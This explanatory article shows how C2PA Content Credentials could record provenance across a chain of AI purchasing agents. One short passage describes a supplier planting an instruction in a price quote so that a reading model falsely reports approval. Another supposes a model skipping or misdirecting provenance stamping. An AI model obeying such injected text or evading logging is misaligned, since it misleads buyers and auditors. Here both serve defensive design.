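# C2PA Content Credentials as a Template for Provenance Between AI Agents

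## What Content Credentials are and what agents send one another

Content Credentials are signed records that accompany an image, video, audio recording or document and describe where it came from and how it has changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes the open standard that defines them. The technical name for a Content Credential is a C2PA manifest, or manifest for short, and the file or data stream it describes is called an asset. A camera that supports the standard writes a manifest into each photograph. An editing program can add a second manifest when somebody crops the picture. The software that checks these records at the reader's end is called a validator.

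AI agents have a similar need. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps, often by calling outside tools. Agents now pass their results to other agents, so the last agent in a chain acts on content it didn't observe being made. C2PA designed manifests for people viewing media, and whether the design also suits agents depends on what agents send one another.

### The coalition and its standard

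C2PA (2026) describes two problems in the introduction to its technical specification. Misattributed and out-of-context material spreads quickly on social platforms, and people have had no secure, standardized, tamper-evident way to attach information about their own work. Anyone with free software can rewrite the author field of an ordinary photograph, and the new entry looks as authentic as the original.

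According to AgentWiki, six organisations founded C2PA in February 2021: Adobe, the chip designer Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic. The Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, which came out of news publishing, supplied requirements. Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sony joined later, and C2PA announced in July 2026 that TikTok had joined its steering committee. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) reports more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates. These are supporting organisations, so the figures don't show how much content carries a manifest.

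C2PA released version 1.0 in December 2021 and spent the next two years mostly adding support for file formats, including camera raw files, GIF, AVI, office documents and fonts. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, changed who signs. In earlier versions, an asset's history could include the names of people and organisations, along with identity documents for them. C2PA removed those features and set up a default list of trusted certificate authorities for hardware and software. Under that default, the camera or editing program, rather than the photographer, signs a photograph's manifest.

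For agents, this change has a benefit and a drawback. A supplier's tool is software, and so is an agent's host program, the ordinary code that sends the model's tool calls and passes results back. Either could hold the kind of certificate that C2PA now intends. But a buyer wants to know that a company stands behind a price, and a software certificate does not establish that on its own.

Version 2.3 is dated December 2025 in the standard's version history and 5 January 2026 on its cover. C2PA (2026) announced it that February. Its additions include live video and plain text, which matters here because language models write plain text. Version 2.4 followed in April 2026 and is listed as the current version in imgkey's *specifications index*, a selective list of image-provenance standards. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) advises against relying on the standard yet for high-stakes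 uses such as financial disclosures.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. For the functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Someone who records a file's hash can therefore check later that the file is the same, without keeping a copy. The function works on bytes, not meaning, so "88.5" and "88.50" give different hashes even though they are the same price.

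A hash by itself offers little protection against a forger, who can alter the file and compute a new hash to match. A digital signature addresses this with two mathematically linked keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that the signer hands out. Software produces the signature from the private key and the data, or usually the data's hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the data. Only someone with the private key can make a signature that passes this check, but that includes a thief who has copied the key.

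A public key is only a long number, so anyone checking a signature also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate pairs a public key with a name, and a certificate authority signs it after checking the applicant. A higher authority may have signed that authority's certificate, and so on up to one that the checker's software already trusts. Web browsers use this system to recognise secure sites, and PDF signatures have used it since 2000 (C2PA, 2025). Because certificates expire, a signer can add a time-stamp from an independent authority as evidence that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

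### A purchase handled by several agents

Suppose a company has AI agents buy 200 office chairs. Three suppliers, A, B and C, each run a tool that returns a price quote. A research agent calls the three tools and summarises the quotes. A writing agent turns the summary into a PDF purchase memo, and a purchasing agent reads the memo and places the order. Each transfer of content from one agent or tool to the next is called a hop.

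The first hop would probably use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, as Model Context Protocol (2026) reported with the July 2026 release. A tool call under MCP is a short message in JSON, a text format made of named fields and values. It gives the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with, here perhaps a tool named `get_quote`, an item and a quantity. Supplier B's tool result might look like this:

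```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "{\"supplier\": \"B\", \"item\": \"office chair\", \"quantity\": 200, \"unit_price\": 88.50, \"currency\": \"EUR\"}"
    }
  ],
  "structuredContent": {
    "supplier": "B",
    "item": "office chair",
    "quantity": 200,
    "unit_price": 88.50,
    "currency": "EUR"
  },
  "isError": false
}
```

The `content` list can hold text, images, audio, links to other resources, or whole resources such as a source file. The `structuredContent` field holds data for programs to read. The quote appears twice because Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the current specification, recommends that servers repeat structured data as text for older clients. Signing only one copy would leave the other unprotected, and the model might read either.

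Nothing in this message proves that supplier B sent it. MCP defines optional annotations for each item of content, but they cover only the intended audience, the priority and the time of modification. Requests carry the client program's name and version, "my-app" and "1.0" in the release's example, but any program could put those values there. The specification includes a warning to developers not to rely on server names, even to tell two servers apart. A remedy does not seem to have been close in the spring of 2026, when the index of MCP's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* listed 36 accepted or final proposals, none with a title about signing tool results or recording the origin of content.

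If supplier B's tool runs on a remote server, the connection is normally encrypted and the server presents a certificate for its web address. This gives the host program good evidence that the quote came from that address unaltered. The check works only during the connection, so once the research agent passes the price on, neither the writing agent nor the purchasing agent after it can repeat it.

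MCP's other safeguards have a similar limit. Siddique (2026) explains in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that authorization determines whether a client may make a call, while tracing gives operators a record of what their own systems reported. That record is only as reliable as whoever kept it, so an auditor or another company's agent would need evidence they can rely on without trusting the operator. Siddique presents an open-source project for producing such evidence and regards this as the natural next thing to build.

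### From the summary to the order

The company's agents might communicate with one another through Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains that MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, while A2A covers how one agent delegates work to another. Version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

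Under A2A, one agent sends another a message, and the receiving agent usually opens a task, a unit of work with an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed". It should return the results as one or more artifacts, not in messages, which are for instructions, questions and progress reports. Agents must not rely on messages to deliver anything critical. An artifact consists of parts, and the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires each part to hold exactly one of text, the raw bytes of a file, a file's URL, or structured data. A part can also have a filename, a media type such as `application/pdf`, and free-form metadata.

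So the research agent would send its summary as a text part. The writing agent would send the memo either as raw bytes or as an address. The choice affects provenance because whoever controls the address can replace the file after the writing agent has sent the address.

A2A also treats every agent as opaque to the others. The purchasing agent receives the memo and the state of the task, but not the writing agent's model, memory, tools or plan. This suits companies that want to cooperate without exposing their systems, but it also means that the purchasing agent cannot see the quotes behind the memo, or even count them. Version 1.0 specifies signatures for agent cards, which agents publish to describe who they are and what they can do. These signatures cover the card but not the artifacts. In the second part of the same guide, Ghumare adds that they protect the card against alteration but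 do not establish whether the organisation behind the key should be given the work.

The order is another MCP tool call, but unlike everything before it, it changes something in the world. MCP has no sessions, so its guidance suggests that a shop's tool create a basket and return an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which later calls then include. The contents of the basket stay on the server, so a record of only the final call, which confirms the order, might contain the basket identifier but no mention of chairs or prices.

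| Hop | What passes | How it travels | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier tools to research agent | Three price quotes | MCP tool results | Structured data |
| Research agent to writing agent | Summary of the quotes | A2A artifact, text part | Free text |
| Writing agent to purchasing agent | Purchase memo (PDF) | A2A artifact, raw bytes or web address | File |
| Purchasing agent to ordering tool | The order | MCP tool call | Action |

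Of the four, the PDF is closest to what C2PA had in mind. A JSON quote or a written summary could also qualify, because the standard's definition of an asset extends the usual notion of a file to "cloud-native and dynamically generated data". An order fits less well because, although the JSON that requests it is also data, the company will care afterwards about whether the purchase happened and who authorised it.

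### Origin, integrity and truth

Say the memo recommends supplier B at 88.50 euros a chair, 17,700 euros in all. Before the purchasing agent commits the money, it would need to know several things about the document:

- whether the quotes came from the suppliers' own tools, and whether the research agent used all three
- whether 88.50 is the figure that supplier B's tool returned
- which agents, models and programs produced the summary and the memo
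- whether anyone changed the PDF after the writing agent finished it
- whether supplier B has the chairs and will honour the price

These mix three separate matters: origin (where content came from), integrity (whether anyone has altered it since) and truth (whether what it states is so). One can fail while another holds. Supplier B might sign and send a quote for chairs that it does not have, and the quote would be false even though its origin and integrity were sound. An impostor might run a tool under supplier B's name and sign its quotes with the impostor's own certificate. The quotes would arrive unaltered, and only a check of the name on the certificate would expose the fraud. If someone replaces the bank details in the finished PDF of the memo, the file no longer matches the hash that the writing agent's software signed, so the integrity check fails.

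If the research agent miscopies 88.50 as 85.80 and its host program then signs the summary, the origin and integrity checks both pass, because the summary has a known origin and nobody has changed it since it was signed. Integrity here means only that the bytes are the ones the signer signed, not that the signer reported its sources faithfully. To catch the error, the purchasing agent would need to compare the summary with supplier B's original quote.

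C2PA is designed to address the origin and integrity of content, not its truth. Its guiding principles rule out judgements about whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". According to the coalition's 2025 white paper, validation does not establish whether that data is "true" either. To establish origin, a validator can check the signer's identity against a certificate, but everything else in the manifest, such as a statement that a certain model wrote the memo, is only as reliable as the signer's honesty and competence. The standard is also opt-in, so a memo without a manifest is not suspect for that reason alone.

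The purchasing agent has to look outside the memo to check whether the price is correct. It could call supplier B's tool again or compare the quote with what the company paid last time. It could also leave the decision to a person. MCP's specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but a manager who sees only the memo and a request for confirmation has no better evidence about the quotes than the agent had.

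## The signed manifest and what it would say about an agent's output

A manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. An assertion is one statement about the asset, for example that a model generated it. The claim ties the assertions together in a list, and the signature protects the claim. C2PA calls the hardware or software that builds the manifest the "claim generator" and the holder of the private key the "signer". The natural claim generator for the purchase memo is the writing agent's host program, because it saves the finished PDF and can keep the key out of the model's reach.

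### How a claim generator builds a manifest

The host program starts by writing the assertions. Each has a label and some data, usually in CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON. The label `c2pa.actions.v2`, for instance, marks a list of operations that people or programs performed on the asset. The host program hashes each assertion separately with one of three permitted versions of SHA-2.

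It then writes the claim, which contains a reference to each assertion and that assertion's hash. The claim also contains the claim generator's name, an identifier for this version of the asset and the location of the signature. The host program signs the encoded claim with the private key and stores the signature beside it, since a signature cannot be part of the data it signs.

One signature therefore protects every assertion. If someone changes the model's name in the memo's manifest, the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they also update the hash, the claim no longer matches the signature. Adding an assertion fails too, because a validator rejects a claim when the manifest contains an assertion that the claim does not list.

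Finally, the host program can add a time-stamp, which C2PA recommends where possible. An auditor might read the memo years later, and without a time-stamp the manifest would stop being valid once the certificate expired or its issuer revoked it. The time-stamp is not evidence of when supplier B quoted its price.

### The mandatory parts

Most manifests are what C2PA calls standard manifests. A standard manifest must contain exactly one hard binding, a hash that ties it to the exact bytes of the asset. The first action it lists must give the asset's origin, either `c2pa.created` for a new asset or `c2pa.opened` for work that starts from an existing one. An opened asset also needs a reference to its ingredient, the earlier asset it comes from. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, a generative model's output counts as created, just as a new photograph does. The memo is a new PDF, so its first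 action would be `c2pa.created`.

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper based on version 2.4 of the standard, adds three details to that action for AI-generated material: the time, the software responsible and a digital source type, which is a code for how the content was made. None of these rules requires the signer to name a model, an author or a company, so the memo's manifest could pass every check and still lack most of the information the purchasing agent is looking for.

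C2PA also defines an update manifest, which adds information when the content has not changed. It has no hard binding of its own and refers to the manifest it updates. If a manager approved the memo after the writing agent finished it, the company could record the approval in an update manifest without changing the memo's text.

### Created and gathered assertions

Since version 2.0, the claim has had separate lists for created and gathered assertions. Created assertions come from the claim generator, and C2PA attributes them to the signer. Gathered assertions come from other components in the workflow. The claim generator hashes them as it does created assertions, so nobody can alter them unnoticed, but the signer does not vouch for their content. C2PA gives the example of information a person typed in. Since version 2.3, the claim generator can put actions in either list.

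The signer's responsibility thus depends on the list, not on whether the signature covers the information. C2PA's example is the GPS location in a photograph's ordinary metadata. The hard binding may protect the location from alteration, but the signer is not responsible for its accuracy. If the camera copies the location into a created assertion, the signer is stating that the photograph belongs to that place.

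The writing agent's model might output a claim that it checked every figure in the memo against the research summary. The host program can't detect such a check, but it can log that it sent the summary to the model, that the model called certain tools and that a PDF came back. The model's claim therefore fits best among the gathered assertions, and the logged events among the created ones.

C2PA's definitions do not mention this case, but listing the model's report as gathered keeps the host program from vouching for false statements that outsiders induce the model to write. Supplier B could hide an instruction in its quote telling any model that reads it to report that the price already has approval. If the instruction survived into the summary and the model obeyed, a host program that listed the report as created would be vouching for the supplier's false statement. There is still an argument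 for the created list. A claim generator can be any software that generates a claim, so a vendor might treat the model and its host program as one product and list everything as created. The purchasing agent would then know who answers for the model's report.

The host program can't always verify even the model's name. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the program can record which model it requested but must rely on the provider to report which one answered. An accurate created assertion would therefore identify the named model as the one requested.

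### A manifest for the purchase memo

The real manifest would be binary. The JSON below is a shortened, readable version. Dots replace hashes and signatures, and references are cut to their labels. The company, the products and all the `com.example` fields are fictional. The company runs the model on its own computers.

```json
{
  "claim": {
    "instanceID": "memo-chairs-001",
    "dc:title": "Purchase memo, 200 office chairs",
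    "specVersion": "2.4.0",
    "alg": "sha256",
    "claim_generator_info": {
      "name": "Example Agent Host",
      "version": "3.2"
    },
    "created_assertions": [
      { "url": "c2pa.hash.data", "hash": "..." },
      { "url": "c2pa.actions.v2", "hash": "..." },
      { "url": "c2pa.ai-disclosure", "hash": "..." },
      { "url": "com.example.agent-run", "hash": "..." }
    ],
    "gathered_assertions": [
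      { "url": "com.example.model-report", "hash": "..." },
      { "url": "cawg.identity", "hash": "..." }
    ],
    "signature": "c2pa.signature"
  },
  "assertions": {
    "c2pa.hash.data": { "hash": "..." },
    "c2pa.actions.v2": {
      "actions": [
        {
          "action": "c2pa.created",
          "when": "2026-12-01T09:30:00Z",
          "softwareAgent": { "name": "Memo Writer", "version": "1.4" },
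          "digitalSourceType": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia",
          "parameters": {
            "relatedAssertions": [
              { "url": "c2pa.ai-disclosure", "hash": "..." }
            ]
          }
        }
      ],
      "allActionsIncluded": true
    },
    "c2pa.ai-disclosure": {
      "modelType": "c2pa.types.model.huggingface.transformers",
      "modelName": "ExampleWriter 2",
      "modelIdentifier": "examplewriter-2",
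      "contentProfile": { "humanOversightLevel": "fully_autonomous" }
    },
    "com.example.agent-run": {
      "run_id": "run-5531",
      "weights_hash": "...",
      "instructions_hash": "...",
      "acting_for": "Example Ltd, purchasing department",
      "spending_limit": "20000 EUR"
    },
    "com.example.model-report": {
      "text": "I checked every figure against the research summary."
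    },
    "cawg.identity": {
      "signer_payload": {
        "referenced_assertions": [
          "c2pa.hash.data",
          "com.example.agent-run"
        ]
      },
      "signature": "..."
    }
  },
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The claim has to name the program that built the manifest, so `claim_generator_info` contains the host program. The writing agent appears under `softwareAgent`, C2PA's field for the software that performed a particular action, whether or not that software uses AI. The `when` field gives the time as stated by the signer. Version 2.3 recommends that signers also indicate whether their list of actions is complete, which this manifest does with `allActionsIncluded`. Leaving out an action would then make the signer's statement false, but a validator could not detect the omission.

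The value of `digitalSourceType` comes from a vocabulary maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. The code `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` is for content that a model created entirely, without using existing media as primary inputs, while `compositeSynthetic` is for a mixture of elements, at least one of them from generative AI. The first code seems right for the memo if the model wrote every word, but the second fits better if an ordinary program pasted in the table of prices.

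The purchasing agent couldn't learn from either code whether the figure 88.50 had passed through a model, which might have miscopied it. C2PA allows more detail, because an action can refer to a region of the asset. One of the white paper's examples marks paragraphs 3 to 5 of a PDF's first section as the work of an AI writing assistant. The host program could mark the memo's prose in the same way and add a separate action for the table.

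### Model, instructions and authority

Version 2.4 introduced the AI disclosure assertion, `c2pa.ai-disclosure`, so C2PA already has fields for a model's name and identifier. Only the model type is mandatory. Several published examples give a software library or file format as the type, such as Hugging Face Transformers or ONNX, and a company that rents a model may not know which library or format the provider uses. The white paper also has an example that gives the type only as "diffusion", so practice is not yet uniform. Google's *ai disclosure assertion.proto* (2026), which is code for reading and writing the assertion, differs slightly from the white paper's example by putting the content's scientific discipline inside the content profile rather than outside it. Software built on one might not find the discipline in a manifest built on the other.

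Google lists three values for human oversight: `fully_autonomous`, `prompt_guided` and `human_validated`. Either of the first two could plausibly apply to the memo, since a person wrote the agent's standing instructions but nobody asked for this particular memo. The third would not record who checked the memo or whether they compared its prices with the quotes.

More information is missing when the content comes from an agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and technologies for identifying AI agents, distinguishes four kinds of identity. The model is the trained artifact. The agent is a configured deployment of it, including its system instructions and the tools it may call. A workload is one running copy, and a delegated identity is an authorization from a person or organisation. The disclosure assertion covers the model. The fictional `com.example.agent-run`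 assertion adds an identifier for the run, a hash of the instructions and the department the agent acts for. It also includes a hash of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, because a name such as "ExampleWriter 2" might stay the same while the weights change.

| Information | Field in the memo's manifest | Who defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Program that built the manifest | `claim_generator_info` | C2PA |
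| Creation of the memo, with time and software | `c2pa.actions.v2` | C2PA |
| Use of a generative model | `digitalSourceType` | IPTC, adopted by C2PA |
| Model name, identifier and human oversight | `c2pa.ai-disclosure` | C2PA, since version 2.4 |
| Exact weights, system instructions and run | `com.example.agent-run` | The company |
| Department the agent acts for, and its limit | `com.example.agent-run` | The company |
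| The model's report on its work | `com.example.model-report` | The company |
| The company's own signature | `cawg.identity` | Creator Assertions Working Group |

C2PA offers another place for the instructions. A claim generator can embed a prompt in the manifest and record it as an ingredient used as input to the model. Anyone who receives the file can then read the prompt, and the white paper warns that prompts may contain personal or sensitive information. Storing only a hash keeps the instructions private, and the company can show an auditor the original text later. The purchasing agent could use the hash to check whether the instructions match a version it already knows, but it couldn't read them.

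Neither method shows that the model followed its instructions. Otsuka and colleagues similarly note that current agent credentials authenticate a token or certificate, not the model's weights, instructions or next action. Recording hashes of the weights and instructions narrows that gap a little, but the only evidence that the host program had loaded those weights and sent those instructions would come from the program itself.

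### Custom assertions

C2PA allows anyone to define new assertions without its approval. Each new assertion's label begins with its creator's internet domain in reverse, as in `com.example`, which keeps two companies from accidentally choosing the same name. In its explainer on Content Credentials, C2PA mentions supply-chain information as one possible use. A company could also define assertions that record its agents' instructions and authority, without waiting for a new version of the standard.

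A validator checks that such an assertion's hash matches and that its data is well formed, but it has no rules for the meaning of `acting_for`. It also doesn't check that the signer controls the domain in the label, so an impostor could use a label that starts with supplier B's domain. These limits matter less inside the company, which can program its own purchasing agent to interpret the fields and accept them only from its own host programs. If supplier B's agents recorded the same information under `principal`, the company's software could verify that the field was correctly signed but couldn't interpret it.

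Small amounts of extra information can go in an action's `parameters` field instead of a separate assertion. However, whoever later uses the memo as an ingredient may redact most assertions in its manifest, leaving a record of the removal, but may not redact the actions. The spending limit should therefore have its own assertion so that it can be redacted. A supplier who saw a limit of 20,000 euros on an order of 17,700 would know that the company could pay more. C2PA also lets a claim generator mix random data into an assertion before hashing it, which makes it impractical to recover a redacted value by guessing.

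### Identity assertions for people and companies

The name in `acting_for` is plain text, and the host program's signature shows only that the program recorded it, not that the company agreed. C2PA dropped its own fields for people and organisations in version 2.0.

The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which is separate from C2PA, now develops assertions of this sort. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* explains that CAWG has also taken over other material that C2PA dropped, such as the fields for stating whether others may use a work to train AI. CAWG's identity specification, *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or organisation use their own credential, independently of the claim generator, to document their relationship to an asset "produced by them or on their behalf".

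In the memo's manifest, the company would sign a list of references to other assertions, including the hard binding and the record of the agent's run. The host program would then add the signed list to the manifest as an identity assertion and sign the claim as usual. The purchasing agent could check the company's signature separately from the host program's. If someone moved the identity assertion into another memo's manifest, the check would fail because the hard binding would be different.

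This signature would be good evidence that the company's credential was used to endorse the memo, and the phrase "on their behalf" suits an agent. The signature's value depends on who or what uses the credential. If a finance manager signs after reading the memo, the signature reflects a human decision. If the host program holds the company's key and signs every memo automatically, the second signature adds the company's name but doesn't reflect a separate judgement about the memo.

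It would also leave the agent's authority unproved. The company would be endorsing a record with a spending limit of 20,000 euros, but the purchasing agent could not trace that limit to a person entitled to set it. The manifest could include an identifier for the authorization, provided that the purchasing agent can look it up. Including the agent's access token, the digital pass that gives it permission to act, would be dangerous because anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it. For longer chains, where one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every recipient trace the authority back to a person.

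### Proposals and products for agents

The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which hosts CAWG, describes a music producer who hands post-production to an AI agent, which assigns harmonisation to a second agent and mastering to a third. In a later dispute, the parties would need a record of every delegation and agent version. The foundation proposes that C2PA cover tools, which it calls deterministic, while CAWG develops lasting identifiers for agents and the delegations between them. The proposal does not specify a format for the identifiers or the delegation records.

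The foundation's dividing line is also doubtful, because generative models can give different outputs for the same input and C2PA already has fields for their work. Delegated authority seems a better test. A program that converts the memo to PDF needs no authority of its own, but the purchasing agent does, even if its behaviour is predictable.

CAWG is also working on "identity hooks", which would let a phone or editing program attest that a user was logged in when it made an asset. The user could attach a name or credential later. They might also suit an agent that works overnight for a manager who reviews the results in the morning. The foundation presents the hooks as a feature for human creators, in contrast to online purchases, which it says need authorization only at the moment of use. That may be enough for a shop, but a company that has to explain a 17,700-euro order to an auditor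 also needs a lasting record.

*AI Identity* gives C2PA the role of "output attribution", which means tying a particular agent's identity to the content it produces. A standard manifest doesn't do this by itself. The signing certificate identifies hardware or software, and a company might run a thousand copies of the writing agent on the same host program. Otsuka and colleagues note elsewhere in the survey that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous copies, but when they discuss C2PA they name no field for telling those copies apart. Current practice would make attribution harder. According to figures they cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If the company's agents shared a signing key in the same way, the signature could not show which agent wrote the memo.

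In May 2026, Digimarc, a company known for digital watermarks, announced a product for agent workflows. According to Help Net Security's *Digimarc adds provenance, audit, and verification controls for AI agent workflows*, it is an MCP server, so an agent's host program can connect to it like any other tool. The server can add provenance information to a file, verify it, retrieve the file's history and keep a log for audits. Digimarc says that it issues a "provenance seal" only if the agent's identity, the file's integrity and the request's timing all meet set criteria. The server can also add a watermark in case the manifest gets lost.

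These are the vendor's claims, and Digimarc was launching the product with a small group of early partners. The announcement gives no test results and does not explain how the server establishes an agent's identity, whose key signs the manifest, or whether the manifest includes the instructions and authority behind the work. The company's product chief says that provenance has to be "enforced by the runtime". That is sound advice for any such design, because if the writing agent's model could choose whether to call the stamping tool, it might skip the call or stamp an earlier draft. The host program can make the call every time, after the PDF is final.

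## Ingredient chains that record earlier inputs

The memo's manifest describes how the writing agent made the PDF, but it doesn't refer to the research summary or the suppliers' quotes. C2PA records such inputs with ingredient assertions, each of which identifies an earlier asset that went into the new one. If the earlier asset has a manifest, the claim generator normally copies that manifest into the new file, along with the manifests of the asset's own ingredients. When this happens at every hop, a validator can follow the chain from the order back to the quotes.

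### The ingredient assertion

Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, describes three versions of the assertion. In the newest, `c2pa.ingredient.v3`, the only field that every ingredient needs is its relationship to the new asset. There are three possible values:

- `parentOf`: the new asset is an edited version or another rendition of the ingredient.
- `componentOf`: the new asset consists of several parts, and the ingredient is one of them.
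- `inputTo`: a computational process, such as an AI model, took the ingredient as input while creating or changing the asset.

Names such as `componentOf` are easy to read backwards. According to a code comment in Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.84.0*, the documentation for a C2PA software library, `componentOf` means that the current asset is part of the ingredient, which is the reverse of the specification's definition.

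If the writing agent's model read the summary, the summary is `inputTo` the memo. If an ordinary program pasted a table of prices from a spreadsheet into the memo, the spreadsheet is `componentOf` the memo. If a manager later opens the memo and corrects a figure, the old memo is `parentOf` the new one. A parent needs a matching `c2pa.opened` action and a component needs a `c2pa.placed` action, but C2PA requires no particular action for an input to a model.

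The research agent's host program might record supplier B's quote in the summary's manifest like this, with hashes and references shortened as before:

```json
{
  "c2pa.ingredient.v3__1": {
    "dc:title": "Quote from supplier B",
    "dc:format": "application/json",
    "relationship": "inputTo",
    "data": { "url": "c2pa.embedded-data__1", "hash": "..." },
    "activeManifest": { "url": "quote-b", "hash": "..." },
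    "claimSignature": { "url": "quote-b/c2pa.signature", "hash": "..." },
    "validationResults": {
      "activeManifest": {
        "success": [
          { "code": "claimSignature.validated" },
          { "code": "signingCredential.trusted" },
          { "code": "assertion.dataHash.match" }
        ],
        "informational": [],
        "failure": []
      },
      "ingredientDeltas": []
    }
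  }
}
```

The `data` field points to the quote, which the host program can embed in the manifest or leave at a web address. The next two fields point to the copy of supplier B's manifest and to the signature inside it. A claim generator can also add a description, a thumbnail or the region of the ingredient it used. C2PA's example of a region is ten seconds of audio from a video, and a single clause of a long contract would be similar.

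### Copied manifests and recorded checks

A manifest store holds a file's manifests. The active manifest describes the file's current state. When the research agent's host program adds quote B as an ingredient, it validates the quote and then copies the quote's manifests into the summary's store, unless a user or a configuration setting prevents this.

When the store already contains a manifest with the same identifier, the host program compares the two hashes. If they match, it keeps one copy. If they differ only because somebody redacted assertions, it keeps one copy with all of those assertions removed. If they differ for any other reason, it keeps both manifests and gives the second a new identifier, since one may have been manipulated.

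The `validationResults` field records what the host program found. An ingredient that fails validation can still be used. C2PA treats a recorded failure as an explicit statement that an actor acknowledged the problem and decided to proceed, and it calls for software to display prominent warnings before that decision. An agent may have nobody watching the screen, so its host program would need a predefined rule, such as stopping any large purchase when a supplier's certificate is untrusted.

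For ingredients further back, the host program records only what differs from the earlier results, under `ingredientDeltas`. Suppose the research agent's host program accepted supplier B's certificate, but the writing agent's host program no longer did. The memo's manifest would then contain a new `signingCredential.untrusted` failure for the quote, so an auditor could see at which hop the problem appeared.

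Some of these results cannot be reproduced later. The store contains the quote's manifest but not necessarily the quote, so a later validator may have no bytes to hash. Under version 2.3 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), a full check of an ingredient covers its signature, certificate, time-stamp and remaining assertions but omits the hard binding. The purchasing agent must therefore rely on the `assertion.dataHash.match` that the research agent's host program recorded. If that program also embedded the exact quote, the company's own software could hash the embedded copy and compare the result with the hash that supplier B signed, although this check is not part of C2PA's validation procedure.

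If a validator trusts the earlier program's results and nobody has redacted the ingredient's manifest, it can also compare one hash of the whole manifest and skip the other checks. This shortcut would suit the purchasing agent, whose company runs the earlier host programs, but an outside auditor would have less reason to accept it.

If an ingredient has no manifest, the validator issues an informational notice that the ingredient's provenance is unknown, unless the relationship is `inputTo`. Almost everything a model reads has that relationship, so a quote of unknown origin could enter the memo's chain without any notice. A company that wants signed quotes would have to enforce the requirement itself.

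### Redacting an ingredient's assertions

Only a later claim generator can redact an assertion, and only from an ingredient's manifest. It deletes the assertion or overwrites its content with zeros, then lists the assertion's address in the new claim. The address includes the assertion's label, so readers can still tell what type of information is missing. C2PA forbids redacting actions or hard bindings.

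The original signature remains valid after a redaction because it covers the claim, which still contains the redacted assertion's hash. But the hash of the whole manifest changes. Older versions of the ingredient assertion refer only to that hash, so validation fails. Version 3 adds the separate reference to the signature, which the redaction does not change.

If the company wants to send supplier B the order with its full chain but hide the competing prices, it can redact the summary's ingredient assertions for quotes A and C. Those suppliers' manifests are then removed from the store unless something else refers to them. The company must also redact any embedded copies of the quotes or the summary. Supplier B could see that two ingredient assertions are missing but could not read the prices.

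Someone could misuse the same procedure to remove a cheaper quote before a manager reads the memo. C2PA's procedure does not involve the original signer, so supplier A could not prevent this. The redaction leaves a record, so the purchasing agent could refuse a memo whose chain has missing ingredients. It has no such protection if the research agent's host program never lists the cheaper quote.

### From three quotes to an order

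Assume that every participant supports C2PA and that the request placing the order counts as an asset. The chain would look like this:

```text
quote A --\
quote B ---+--> summary --> memo --> order
quote C --/
```

Every arrow is an `inputTo` relationship, and the order's store contains six manifests. An auditor who receives the order with this store can check the following:

| Part of the chain | What the auditor can check | What needs further evidence |
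|---|---|---|
| The order | The signature, the certificate and the order's exact bytes | Whether the purchase went through |
| Memo to order | The memo's signature, and that the order refers to this particular manifest | The PDF's bytes, which require the file |
| Summary to memo | The summary's signature and the recorded result of its byte check | Whether the memo repeats the summary's figures |
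| Quotes to summary | Each supplier's signature and certificate, and the recorded byte checks | The prices, which require the quotes themselves |

If the summary gave the miscopied price of 85.80, the auditor could find the error by opening the embedded quote. Without the chain, the auditor would have to ask supplier B for the quote and decide whether to believe the answer.

The purchasing agent's model would have trouble reading a binary manifest store. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* defines a readable JSON version, which includes redactions and any available changes in ingredients' validation results. This version is derived from the store, and nobody can verify it independently. A JSON version supplied by the writing agent could contain invented results, so the purchasing agent's host program should validate the original store and produce the JSON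 itself.

### How fast a chain grows

The order's chain is small because only one step branches. Suppose instead that every output draws on *k* separate earlier outputs, over *d* steps. The final output has one manifest, its inputs have *k*, their inputs have *k*², and so on:

N = 1 + k + k² + … + k^d = (k^(d+1) − 1)/(k − 1)

The closed form applies when *k* is greater than 1. With three inputs and five steps, N is (729 − 1)/2, or 364. At an assumed 4 kB per manifest, the store would take up about 1.5 MB. Real manifests vary in size with their certificates, thumbnails and embedded data, but even 4 kB is about 40 times the length of supplier B's quote.

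Shared ingredients reduce the total because the claim generator doesn't copy a manifest that is already in the store. If all the outputs at one step use the same *k* outputs from the step before, the count falls to *kd* + 1. The table shows both cases for five steps.

| Inputs per output | Manifests, all separate | Size at 4 kB each | Manifests, inputs shared | Size at 4 kB each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
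| 2 | 63 | 252 kB | 11 | 44 kB |
| 3 | 364 | 1.5 MB | 16 | 64 kB |
| 5 | 3,906 | 15.6 MB | 26 | 104 kB |
| 10 | 111,111 | 444 MB | 51 | 204 kB |

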